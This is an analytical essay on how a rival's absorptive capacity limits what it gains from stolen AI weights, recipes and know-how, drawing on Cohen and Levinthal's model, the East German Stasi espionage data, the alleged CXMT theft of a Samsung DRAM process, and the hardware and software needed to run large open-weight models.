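# Absorptive capacity and a rival's ability to exploit stolen AI knowledge

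## What absorptive capacity is and what can be stolen from an AI developer

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and use it. The business scholars Cohen and Levinthal defined it this way in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), with companies and commercial ends in mind. Others have since applied it to groups and whole countries.

Theft is one way to acquire outside knowledge. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) holds several kinds of asset that competitors, governments and criminals would like to have. Some work almost as soon as somebody copies them, while others are instructions for a long and expensive engineering job. A "rival" here is the firm, state or group that receives a stolen asset and tries to use it. How much a rival gains depends on which asset it received and on its absorptive capacity, meaning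 what it could already do.

### Why a firm has to do its own research

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that research and development (R&D) both produces new information and makes a firm better at learning from its competitors and from university and government laboratories. Economists had long considered only the new information, which they assumed other firms could pick up at almost no cost. On that view, a firm whose findings leak has less reason to do research at all. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, state Cohen and Levinthal's point more strongly, saying that a firm can exploit its competitors' findings only by doing R&D of its own.

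The argument starts from how individuals learn. People store new facts by linking them to things they already know, so the more they know about a subject, the more easily they learn more about it. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment on students learning the programming language LISP. Those who already knew another language, Pascal, learned LISP much more effectively than those for whom it was the first, partly because they better understood what the various programming concepts meant. This effect requires sustained practice on related problems rather than a brief look at the background material, and a research department gets that practice by doing research.

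In an organisation, knowledge also has to travel from the person who first meets it to the people who will use it. A single expert who follows outside work and explains it to colleagues is of limited help if they lack the background to understand the explanation. Hiring helps less than one might expect, because much of what makes an engineer useful is knowledge of the firm's own routines, equipment and needs, which nobody has written down and newcomers learn only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite earlier findings of considerable delays before new technical staff were properly integrated.

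They also describe an extreme outcome they call lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge in it, however valuable. Catching up grows more expensive with each period missed. The firm also becomes unable to notice that it should catch up, because it no longer understands the signals. A locked-out rival could have a valuable stolen document and not recognize its value.

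The statistical support comes from Cohen and Levinthal's study of American manufacturers. They combined R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 in 1,719 business units of 318 firms with a survey in which R&D managers rated how relevant various sciences were to progress in their industry. If learning requires research, firms should respond to useful outside knowledge with more R&D when that knowledge is hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal treated basic science as harder to absorb than applied science, because nobody produces it to meet a particular firm's needs. In one estimation, R&D spending as a share of sales was 0.189 percentage points higher for each additional point of a basic science's relevance on the seven-point scale, and 0.080 points lower for each additional point of an applied science's relevance. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even spent more on R&D where more knowledge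 leaked between competitors, though this result fell just short of statistical significance under one estimation method.

These figures show that firms spent as if learning required research, but they don't show the learning itself, because the data included no direct measure of how easy the knowledge was to learn. Later studies provide some support. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) lists supporting results from industries in thirteen countries and from a case study of pharmaceutical firms. However, this literature is about ordinary leakage between businesses, so applying it to espionage is an inference.

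### The formula, and what theft does to it

The 1989 model puts the argument into one line. Written out for a single firm, it is:

z = M + γ(θ·ΣM_others + T)

- z is the amount the firm adds to its technical knowledge.
- M is the firm's own R&D.
- ΣM_others is the R&D of all its competitors added together.
- θ (theta) is the share of the competitors' knowledge that gets out, from 0 for perfect secrecy to 1 for none.
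- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the findings of university and government laboratories.
- γ (gamma) is the share of all this available outside knowledge that the firm can absorb, again between 0 and 1. It rises with the firm's own R&D and falls as the knowledge becomes harder to learn.

The firm's own research therefore counts twice, once as M and once inside γ. Leahy and Neary restate the relation without T, as the firm's own research plus the product of a spillover rate, its absorptive capacity and its rivals' research.

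A developer that guards its secrets well keeps θ, the spillover rate, low, and theft by a hacker, a spy or a departing employee raises it. Theft does not change γ, the rival's absorptive capacity, because copying a file does not train the people who will have to read it. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, points out that Cohen and Levinthal's original model keeps spillovers and absorptive capacity separate, whereas his own version merges them into a single rate. An employee who joins the rival is a partial exception, since that person's skill also raises γ.

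In an invented example, the leader's knowledge is 100, T is 0, and a theft raises θ from 0.2 to 0.9. A weak rival with γ = 0.1 gets 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 from the leader before the theft and 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 after it, a gain of 7. A strong rival with γ = 0.8 goes from 16 to 72, a gain of 56, so the same stolen material is worth eight times as much to it as to the weak rival. If the weak rival can then raise its γ from 0.1 to 0.2, it gains another 9, more than the theft itself brought. Anything that supplies expertise, whether new staff or, possibly, AI agents, therefore becomes more valuable to a rival that already holds stolen material.

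Leahy and Neary find it unsatisfactory that γ depends on the firm's own research but not on how much its rivals know. A beginner would then absorb the same fraction of a leader's knowledge whether the leader was one year ahead or ten. They compare this with a formula by the economists Kamien and Zang, in which the usable share is (1 − δ)(x/X)^δ, where x is the firm's own research, X that of its rivals and δ (delta) the difficulty of absorbing it. With δ at 0.5, a firm that does a quarter as much research as the leader can use 25 per cent of the leader's findings, and a firm that does a hundredth as much can use 5 per cent. Under this formula, the share a weak rival can use falls as the leader pulls ahead, even if the rival's own research stays the same.

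A more serious fault of both versions, for the study of theft, is that they treat knowledge as a quantity that comes in any amount, so that a firm which absorbs 90 per cent of something gets 90 per cent of the benefit. Technical instructions often do not work that way, because a recipe with one missing step may yield nothing. Suppose a recipe has ten necessary steps and a rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting the whole recipe right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. At 80 per cent a step, it is about 11 per cent. Small differences in competence can therefore decide whether the rival gets a working result, and its ability to find and repair the faulty step matters most. The model is also static, as Cohen and Levinthal themselves call it, so it does not distinguish a rival that needs three years to absorb a stolen method from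 one that needs three weeks.

### Holding knowledge and being able to use it

In *Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension* (2002), Zahra and George split absorptive capacity into two parts. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire outside knowledge and make sense of it. Realised capacity is the ability to combine that knowledge with what the organisation already does and turn the result into products. Applied to theft, the split separates a rival whose analysts can explain a stolen design from one whose engineers can build it. Todorova and Durisin objected in 2007 that the two capacities are not so clearly separate, because an organisation sometimes has to change how it thinks before it can make sense of new knowledge. The objection is fair, but the distinction is still useful for describing a rival with good analysts and no factory.

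The factory itself is a complementary asset, a concept Teece used in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) to explain why others so often make the money from a firm's invention. Complementary assets are the things needed to earn money from an invention, such as manufacturing, distribution and service. Where imitation is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns them. For stolen AI knowledge, the complementary assets are chips, data, equipment and staff. States face a similar gap between having a model and being able to use it. Tran (2026) observes in *Who Can Change Course?* that a model hosted at home may still depend on chips and software updates from abroad.

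Tacit knowledge is know-how that people hold through practice and that documents leave out. Because of it, a recipe that looks complete can lack a step that nobody meant to hide. The standard illustration is *The TEA Set* (1974), a study by the sociologist Harry Collins of laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The design was in print, but Collins found no laboratory that had got the laser to work from written accounts alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who knew how to make one work. The study shows that competent physicists can fail even with the published description in front of them, though it covered one device and a small number of laboratories and does not show that written instructions are useless in general. A rival with a stolen document and no one to ask is in much the same position as the physicists who failed.

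### What a thief can take

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by running the program on data and automatically adjusting them after each error, so that the next attempt is slightly better. The first and largest stage is pretraining, which uses a broad body of text and other data. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into something useful, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. Both training and inference need computing power, or compute, which in practice means large numbers of specialised chips, but training a leading model needs far more compute in one place than answering a single question does.

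From this follow the main things worth stealing.

| Asset | What it is | How a rival might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers, stored as a file, which with the right software make up a working model | By copying the file |
| Recipe | The methods, settings, data choices and code with which a developer trains a model | From documents, code, or the people who wrote them |
| Code | Programs for training, testing and running models | By copying the developer's code store |
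| Infrastructure designs | Plans for chips, networks and data centres, and for the software that makes many chips work as one | From engineering files |
| Model outputs | The answers a model gives | By asking it questions in bulk |
| Know-how | What staff have learned by doing the work | By hiring them, or talking to them |

The rows overlap. A training recipe usually exists in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads, so a thief can target whichever is least protected. Weights also reveal part of the recipe, since anyone who holds them can study how the model is built. Outputs differ from the other entries because a developer that sells access to its model routinely provides them to customers. They matter because a rival can train its own model on them, a process called distillation, and so acquire some of the original model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

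Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models. Stealing a model's weights therefore benefits a rival only to the extent that the stolen model is better than those already free to download.

A stolen recipe needs more work before it is useful. A sensible rival would start with validation experiments, which are smaller trial runs that test whether a method works on the rival's own data, code and chips before it commits to a full run. Settings that suited the original developer's equipment may not suit the rival's. The experiments also reveal missing steps, so they require staff who can tell a method that does not work from one they have set up wrongly.

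### Weights and insights

The most direct comparison of these assets is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND, an American research organisation, published in July. The report uses "algorithmic insights" for the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, including ways of training a model, improving it afterwards and running it more cheaply. The term covers the recipe and much of the code and know-how in the table, but not weights or raw data.

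On their account, stolen weights give a rival capability at once, because it can run the model or adapt it with some further training, without doing any research of its own. An insight gives no working model, but it can improve every model the rival builds from then on, which makes some insights more strategically valuable than any single set of weights. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. A rival that had stolen the method before its inventors published it could have made each language model it trained afterwards more usable.

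A stolen recipe is worth something only to a rival with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a rival without these might sell the insight to somebody better equipped, or use it to close one particular gap.

In the 1989 formula, this comparison means that γ depends on the asset as well as the rival. Cohen and Levinthal allowed for an extreme case in which anyone can use outside knowledge without special expertise, so a firm's own R&D does not affect how much it absorbs. Recipes are far from this case, whereas weights come close to it, although running a very large model takes hardware and some skill.

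This claim rests on reasoning, and nobody has measured it yet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues scanned the literature and consulted twenty experts, mainly about routes of theft and methods of protection, and they say they do not try to quantify the effect of losing a given insight. Past cases of theft and copying can test the claim. If it is right, stolen weights should soon help strong and weak rivals alike, provided they have the hardware, while stolen recipes should help strong rivals a good deal and weak ones hardly at all. The claim would be weakened if a group with little experience trained a leading model from a stolen recipe, or if a well-equipped rival got nothing out of stolen weights.

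How quickly a rival can apply stolen insights matters more than the formula suggests, because insights go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival that obtained a year of these improvements, and could apply them all, would need about a third of the compute for the same result. But some insights stay exclusive for only a few weeks before another laboratory finds them independently. A rival that needs a year to put such an insight into practice will often gain only what it could have read in the meantime.

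Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but some of the most valuable are very short. The researchers note that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. They give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its central idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

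A short secret is easy to steal but not necessarily easy to use. An insight can be shared in a short conversation because the listener already has the background knowledge. A researcher who has spent years training language models may avoid months of failed experiments after hearing one sentence about what to change, but that sentence means almost nothing to someone who has never trained one. In the formula's terms, a compact insight can raise θ almost to 1 in one evening while γ stays as low as it was. The rivals best placed to profit from a careless remark are therefore the developer's nearest competitors, whose staff attend the same social events and know enough to use what they hear.

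## Stolen industrial technology in East Germany and in memory chips

Economists can seldom measure what a thief gains from stolen technology, because neither spies nor the people they supply publish records. East Germany is an exception. Its Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, logged the scientific and technical material that informants in the West sent home, and an electronic copy of the log happened to survive the end of the state. In a more recent case, South Korean prosecutors say that engineers took a Samsung chip-making process to a Chinese start-up. There are no comparable statistics for that case, but there are dates and court judgments.

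### The Stasi's log

The log lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. The informants were mostly engineers and other mid-level salaried staff. The median informant delivered four items, while one source at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344. For each item, a Stasi evaluator recorded the date, the source and a few keywords. The Stasi then passed the material to state-owned companies and research institutes that might use it. Companies also sent wish lists to the Stasi, and the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena had a Stasi branch office on its premises.

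Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used this log to estimate how much the stolen material helped East German industry. They conclude that without it, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. An earlier version of the paper (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the method at length and gives an estimate less than half as large.

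The 2017 version assigned just over half of the 2,000 most frequent keywords to one or more of 16 industries. This linked 151,627 items to at least one industry, and an item could count towards several. About 100,000 items concerned computers, electronics and office equipment, and 33,000 concerned chemicals. Machine building had about 23,000, as did the energy and water utilities.

They measured results by total factor productivity, meaning how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Their East German data came from Gerhard Heske, who had reconstructed output and investment from original records and confidential internal documents. Political manipulation of East German statistics tended to happen later, when the figures were published.

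### Separating espionage from other causes

A government that sends its spies after an industry's secrets is likely to give that industry money and staff as well. A simple comparison would credit the spies with the effects of both. Glitz and Meyersson therefore estimated an equation of this form across industries and three-year periods:

Δ ln(W/E) = ρ·(S/Y) + η·P − θ·ln(W/E) + industry effects + period effects

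- W/E is West German productivity in an industry divided by East German productivity in the same industry. The left side is the change in its logarithm over three years, so a negative number means that East Germany was catching up relative to the West.
- S is the number of items about the industry that spies delivered in the previous three years, and Y is the industry's East German output in millions of euros.
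- P is the difference between the two countries in patent applications per million euros of output, as a stand-in for ordinary research.
- The term with θ allows for the tendency of industries that are far behind to catch up anyway.
- The industry effects absorb whatever held one industry back throughout, and the period effects absorb whatever changed for the whole country at one time.

The estimate of ρ (rho), the effect of espionage, is −0.049. The supply of stolen material varied a good deal between industries and over time, with a standard deviation of 1.4 items per million euros of output. If an industry had received 1.4 more items per million euros of output, the logarithm of its gap would have shrunk by 0.049 × 1.4, or about 0.07, which means the ratio would have fallen by roughly 7 per cent. Leaving out electronics, which the spies targeted most, barely changes the result.

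The Stasi might still have concentrated on industries where the gap was about to change for other reasons. The estimate would be too small if the Stasi favoured industries that were going to fall behind, and too large if it favoured those about to catch up. Glitz and Meyersson therefore estimated the effect using only the information they would have expected from informants who were already active in 1970, which gave −0.066. This expected supply did not depend on later plans, because an engineer with a cover career in one West German company could not easily switch to another industry when East Berlin's priorities changed. They also used the drop in information after productive informants stopped reporting, which probably often happened for unrelated reasons such as retirement, and got −0.121. Neither figure differs from the original estimate by more than chance would allow.

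Finally, they ran the same test on 18 other developed countries, none of which received the stolen material. The log did not predict how these countries fared against West Germany, apart from a weak result for Luxembourg. It should have done so if it merely reflected how inventive West German industry was at the time.

The case that espionage raised East German productivity is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The study covers only 16 industries, and its main estimates range from −0.033 to −0.121 depending on the method.

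### Which industries gained

According to the 2017 figures, West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. Without espionage, the ratio would have been about 3.1. Two decades of theft therefore narrowed the gap modestly.

The improvement was still large compared with the cost of the spying. Glitz and Meyersson value it at 4.6 billion euros of extra output in 1988. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence service put its yearly operating budget at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German ones. That budget covered only obtaining the material. The companies that received the material had to find the engineers, machines and trial production to use it, so the true return was lower.

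Stolen information helped most in the industries closest to their West German counterparts. Glitz and Meyersson sorted their observations into four groups by how far the industry was behind. The effect of espionage was −0.388 in the closest group, −0.128 and −0.065 in the next two, and a statistically insignificant −0.032 in the group furthest behind. The same amount of stolen material thus had about twelve times as much effect in the closest group as in the furthest. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, since engineers close to the frontier were presumably better able to use what they received. Kamien and Zang's formula predicts the same pattern, because in it the usable share of a leader's findings shrinks as the leader pulls ahead.

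Earlier research on ordinary R&D had found the opposite, with larger returns in industries further from the frontier. One possible reason for the difference is that a backward firm can direct its own research at problems it is ready to solve, whereas spies deliver whatever the leader is working on.

Most of the material was probably dispensable. From 1980 the Stasi graded part of the incoming material, and only 2.8 per cent of the graded items received the top mark, "very valuable". These items had by far the largest effect. Items with an average mark made up two-thirds of the total and had an effect indistinguishable from zero. The grades are an imperfect guide, because items rated poor also had a noticeable effect.

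East German electronics received about two-thirds of the stolen items but still fell further behind West Germany. West German electronics firms were 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson calculate that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage. This probably overstates the benefit of espionage, because the calculation applies the average effect of an item to every industry. Electronics was much further behind than the average industry, so it should have gained less from each item.

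### Whether theft displaced research

Cohen and Levinthal argued that doing research also makes a firm better at using other people's research. If they are right, a rival that steals instead of doing its own research weakens its ability to use what it steals.

East German industries applied for fewer patents after they received more stolen material. When an industry received 1.4 more stolen items per million euros of output, its patent applications over the next three years fell by about 0.16 per million euros, half the East German average. West German patenting did not change. The historian Kristie Macrakis had already used the Stasi's files to describe this displacement. The Stasi counted it as a benefit and estimated that it had saved the economy about 75 million marks in R&D spending.

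Glitz and Meyersson also estimated what would have happened if East Germany had never spied and had done more research instead. By their estimate, the loss of that research cancelled roughly a quarter of the gains from espionage. The true loss may have been larger, since the calculation includes the inventions that East German engineers did not make but not the skill they did not acquire. But the fall in patent applications may exaggerate the fall in technical work, because an engineer who takes apart and rebuilds a foreign computer learns a good deal without producing anything new to patent. The data do not show which error is larger. In a magazine article that OODA Loop reposted, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up" but says it will not make a country a world leader.

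### The one-megabit chip

Copying worked well for East Germany in the early years of computing. By 1970 its engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. In the 1980s the country attempted something much harder, a one-megabit memory chip, which stores about a million bits.

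In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. According to Macrakis's account, quoted by Glitz and Meyersson, a source code-named Zelter delivered information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits in May 1988 and a memory chip in June. Another source, Joker, obtained the technology for the one-megabit chip, which Macrakis dates to 3 September 1988. Nine days later, the company presented its own chip to Erich Honecker, the East German leader. If Macrakis's date is right, Joker's delivery came too late to influence that chip.

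According to the DDR Museum in Berlin, each East German chip would have cost 100 times as much as its counterpart from Japan's Toshiba. Toshiba had already been mass-producing its chip for two years and was developing a four-megabit successor.

A team that makes one working chip has understood the design. Making chips cheaply also requires very clean factories, precise machines, pure materials and engineers who can find out why most of a batch has failed. East Germany lacked these complementary assets even for much simpler products. In *Out of Sight* (2008), the historian Jonathan Zatlin describes how Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the Stasi's most capable buyers of forbidden technology, and a colleague negotiated in July 1985 to buy 50,000 memory chips of 64 kilobits each from a South Korean manufacturer. The Koreans wanted about 3 marks a chip, whereas the East German producer charged about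 6. They also agreed to print an East German manufacturer's name on the chips. During the talks, Ronneberger's colleague blurted out that the main purpose was to save face before the party leadership.

Ronneberger also obtained chip and microprocessor designs from Toshiba. Zatlin argues in *Out of Sight* that such successes did not matter, because East German industry could not use them. Glitz and Meyersson are less negative, finding that electronics would have fallen further behind without the theft. But in both accounts, the gap in electronics did not narrow. Macrakis, whom OODA Loop also cites, says that industrial espionage stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s, when East Germany turned to advanced computing.

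### Samsung's process at CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is a Chinese maker of DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Prosecutors in Seoul say that soon after CXMT started in 2016, it hired a former Samsung department head, surnamed Kim, to run its development, and that Kim recruited the engineers it needed to bring over one particular Samsung process. According to *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?* in Korea JoongAng Daily, CXMT allegedly used shell companies to hide the recruitment, rotated staff between offices, and had a plan for anyone who faced arrest or a travel ban to warn the others by sending four heart emoji.

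The process was 18-nanometre, part of what the industry calls the 10-nanometre class. Samsung had spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won, more than a billion dollars, developing it. According to prosecutors, no other company was mass-producing DRAM of this class at the time (Jacobs, *Ten former Samsung employees charged over DRAM technology leak to China*).

Prosecutors say that a Samsung researcher, surnamed Jeon, copied out the company's Process Recipe Plan before he left for CXMT. The plan is the core document for about 600 manufacturing steps, from patterning the silicon to testing the finished chips. Tom's Hardware gives the number as 620 in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. Jeon wrote the steps by hand on 12 pages of a notebook, because Samsung's security systems could more easily detect copied files or photographs of a screen. CXMT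 also allegedly obtained details of the process used by SK hynix, another Korean company, by offering large equipment orders to one of SK hynix's suppliers.

The notes fit 600 steps on 12 pages, or 50 a page, which leaves about a line for each. A line can hold a setting, but hardly the reason for it or what to do when it fails. Small errors also add up. If a team had an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, it would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting all 600 right. At 99.9 per cent a step, the chance would still be only 55 per cent. However, CXMT had hired the man who wrote the notes. He had spent almost three decades at Samsung, according to TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026).

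CXMT's engineers presumably had to run many trial batches to adjust the process to their own equipment, but press reports on the case contain far more about the copying than about this work. The adjustment took at most about seven years, the time between CXMT's founding and the start of its mass production of 10-nanometre-class DRAM in 2023.

CXMT's seven years is longer than the five Samsung needed to develop the process, but Samsung was already an established manufacturer, whereas CXMT also had to build a company. The prosecutors argue that the stolen recipe let CXMT skip much of the usual trial and error, and that its success is "difficult to explain" otherwise. This is plausible, but the prosecutors are trying to win a case, and nobody knows how long CXMT would have taken without the recipe.

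So far, the courts have convicted individual engineers. A court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison in February 2025, and an appeal reduced this to six. The Supreme Court then ordered a retrial, which ended in April 2026 with a sentence of more than six years (The Straits Times, *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*). Korea JoongAng Daily gives his final sentence as six years and four months. Jeon received seven years and is appealing. In late 2025, prosecutors announced charges against ten people. Jacobs describes all ten as former Samsung employees, five of them key development staff, but Korea JoongAng Daily says the ten include people connected to SK hynix and to suppliers.

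Jeon testified that CXMT had planned from the start to build on Samsung's technology, Korean media reported in July 2026. But he is a defendant and may gain from presenting the theft as the company's idea. CXMT did not immediately respond to a request for comment after the April ruling, and Samsung has not announced any action against the company.

### Documents with and without the people

Carl Zeiss Jena and CXMT both wanted to make memory chips that a foreign leader already produced, and both allegedly had stolen material from abroad to work with. The Stasi's informants were useful only while they kept their jobs in the West, so they sent documents and samples to East Germany, but their tacit knowledge stayed with them at Siemens or Texas Instruments. If the prosecutors are right, CXMT obtained the recipe and also hired people with such knowledge, which gave it some absorptive capacity.

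CXMT also had the money to place large equipment orders, and it spent seven years on its product. Carl Zeiss Jena took less than two years to get from its application to the ceremony with Honecker. It hurried partly for political reasons, and it did not need to make a chip cheaply to present it at a ceremony.

It is too early to tell whether theft has displaced research at CXMT, as it seems to have done in East Germany. The company has built more advanced products on the process. In 2024 it began volume production of HBM2, a type of stacked memory for AI chips, about two years earlier than the public had expected. Jacobs notes that this is still several generations behind the leaders. A firm that depended entirely on one stolen process would have struggled to get that far, although CXMT may also have had outside help with the later products.

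The comparison is also biased because prosecutors are more likely to pursue a thief whose products reach the market. Rivals that stole a recipe but failed to make a product from it therefore rarely become known.

### The embargo and central planning

East Germany and CXMT differed in more obvious ways than their absorptive capacity. Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict what East Germany could buy, and central planning hurt its economy. These handicaps alone might explain East Germany's poor return on stolen technology.

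Relative to output, West German industry imported about eight times as much as East German industry. If a lack of foreign machinery had kept East Germany from using stolen knowledge, espionage should have helped least in the industries with the largest shortfall in imports. Glitz and Meyersson estimated the effect for four groups of observations, ordered from the smallest shortfall to the largest, as −0.060, −0.073, −0.057 and −0.023. The effect is weakest where the shortfall is largest, as the objection predicts, but the differences could be due to chance. The test is also crude, because it counts all imports, whether or not CoCom restricted them. Theft is also more valuable where a country cannot buy the product, which could hide the harm from missing machines.

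Central planning applied to every industry, so it cannot explain on its own why stolen material had twelve times as much effect in some industries as in others. It could if planning did the most harm in complex, fast-moving industries, which were often the furthest behind. Nobody has ruled this out, and some evidence suggests that the fault lay with the system rather than the people in it. Glitz and Meyersson cite research which found that East German workers' skills transferred well to the western economy after unification. Zatlin describes how Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, had a 1981 report on the damage that the leadership's economic policies were doing to industry destroyed and made its authors apologise. When Ronneberger found a Western businessman who delivered forbidden components quickly and without trouble, his superiors took this as a sign that the man was a spy.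 They investigated the businessman for a year, found nothing, and still barred Ronneberger from dealing with him.

Planning and the embargo alone do not easily explain why East Germany could build copies of a 1960s IBM computer in series around 1970 but could not make a memory chip at a tolerable cost twenty years later. It was a planned economy under embargo in both periods, although the West tightened the restrictions in the 1980s. The chip required far more precise equipment and much more production experience, and the stolen documents supplied neither.

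The objection is partly right, but it does not replace absorptive capacity as an explanation. An embargo works by withholding complementary assets, and an organisation that destroys unwelcome reports is bad at learning, however good its engineers are. The difference between these problems matters when judging other rivals, because a rival that only lacks machines can recover quickly once it finds a seller, while one that punishes people for reporting failures will keep wasting stolen knowledge even after the machines arrive.

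## Running a very large model from its weights

According to South Korean prosecutors, CXMT needed both Samsung's process notes and Samsung's engineers. If Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are right that stolen weights provide capability immediately, a rival should need less to use them. Thieves do not publish accounts of running stolen models, but many people run open-weight models, and the files they download are the same kind that a thief would copy.

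Two Chinese models show what it takes to run a very large model from its weights. DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, in December 2024 and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in late July 2026. Both are probably easier to run than a stolen model would be, because their developers want outsiders to be able to run them.

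### Architecture, tokenizer and software

A weight file is a set of large tables of numbers. The model's architecture specifies the order in which a program must combine the tables and the operations in between. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, which process a text one after another. In 58 of them, most of each layer's weights sit in 256 separate blocks called experts. For each token (a short word or a piece of a longer one), a small component called the router picks eight experts in each of these layers. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need other experts.

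The program also needs the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer has about 128,000 entries. With the wrong tokenizer, the model receives gibberish and produces gibberish. A model trained for conversation also needs text in a particular layout, with markers that show who is speaking and where a request to use another program begins.

Developers of open-weight models supply all this. Moonshot AI's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of an earlier Kimi release, contains 62 weight files, a configuration file, a conversation template, some code and deployment guides. One code file carries DeepSeek's name, which suggests that Moonshot built on DeepSeek's design. If so, people who could already run DeepSeek's models had little more to learn to run this one. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide*,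 the previous version's deployment method still works because the architecture has not changed.

Kimi K3 was harder to run because Moonshot had changed the architecture. Most of its layers keep a summary of the conversation in a fixed amount of memory, while the others store something for every token. Most people run large models with one of two free programs, vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that its developers had to redesign how the program manages memory for these layers, write new routines for the chips, and replace the usual conversation template with a small program. They previewed this work a week before Moonshot released the weights. A rival that stole an equally unusual model would have to do the same work itself, without the designers' help.

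### How much of the design the file reveals

A thief might get the weights without the configuration or the code. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that a weight file contains at least a list of tables with their sizes, and usually a descriptive name for each. An engineer could count the layers and experts from such a list. The list would not show that K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, because that number is a setting and does not change the size of any table. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 has 69 layers of the new kind and 24 of the older kind, but it took those numbers from the configuration file that Moonshot had published.

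Guesses about the effort needed to reconstruct an undisclosed architecture vary enormously. Another participant put it anywhere between many person-months and millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the model contains. He added that Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, took a fair amount of work to run properly even though people had a paper and a faulty program to start from. Nobody has tested these offhand estimates. According to the same discussion, a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach some of the code too, which makes the problem less likely to arise. This is plausible because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a developer can keep weights in one isolated place, but its code is spread across many employees' computers.

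Weights reveal much less about how a model was made. Banerjee says in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and by his own account hasty essay, that they show the architecture "but not much else". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model, which is compatible with Banerjee's claim because a new architecture is an innovation. The training data stay hidden. Anyone can download all of K3, yet NVIDIA's description of the model lists the amount of training data and how they were collected and labelled as undisclosed.

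Banerjee mentions as an exception that a developer might train a model on its internal documents, and a thief could then get secrets out of the model by asking for them. A commenter on his essay doubted that this would work, because current models do not recite the methods used to train them, and those methods were probably never in their training data.

### Fitting the weights into memory

A chip works fast only on numbers in its own memory, so the weights should fit into the combined memory of the chips that run the model. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes (GB). Specialised chips usually come eight to a machine. Eight chips with 80 GB each have a total of 640 GB, which is 31 GB too little, but eight with 141 GB each have 1,128 GB, which is enough. The experiments in *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3 on such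 a machine, with eight Nvidia H200 chips and the free SGLang program.

Some of the remaining 457 GB is needed for a cache of intermediate results, which the model keeps for every token of a conversation to avoid recalculating them as it writes. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) puts this cache at 70 kilobytes per token for a model of DeepSeek-V3's type. With the simplest ways of splitting a model across chips, each chip keeps its own copy of the cache. Each of the eight chips has about 57 GB left after its share of the weights, enough for some 800,000 tokens, or a hundred conversations of 8,000 tokens each. The true number is lower because the program also needs working memory.

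DeepSeek designed its model to keep this cache small. In other models the cache can become larger than the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a model with only 7 billion weights. The weights take up about 18 GB, and the cache for a single text of about half a million tokens takes up about 77 GB.

Moonshot publishes K3 in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, for most weights. At half a byte each, the weights would take up 1,400 GB, but according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips, the files come to 1,561 GB, presumably because some of the tables use a more precise format. Spheron says the extra 160 GB are enough to stop the model from loading on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

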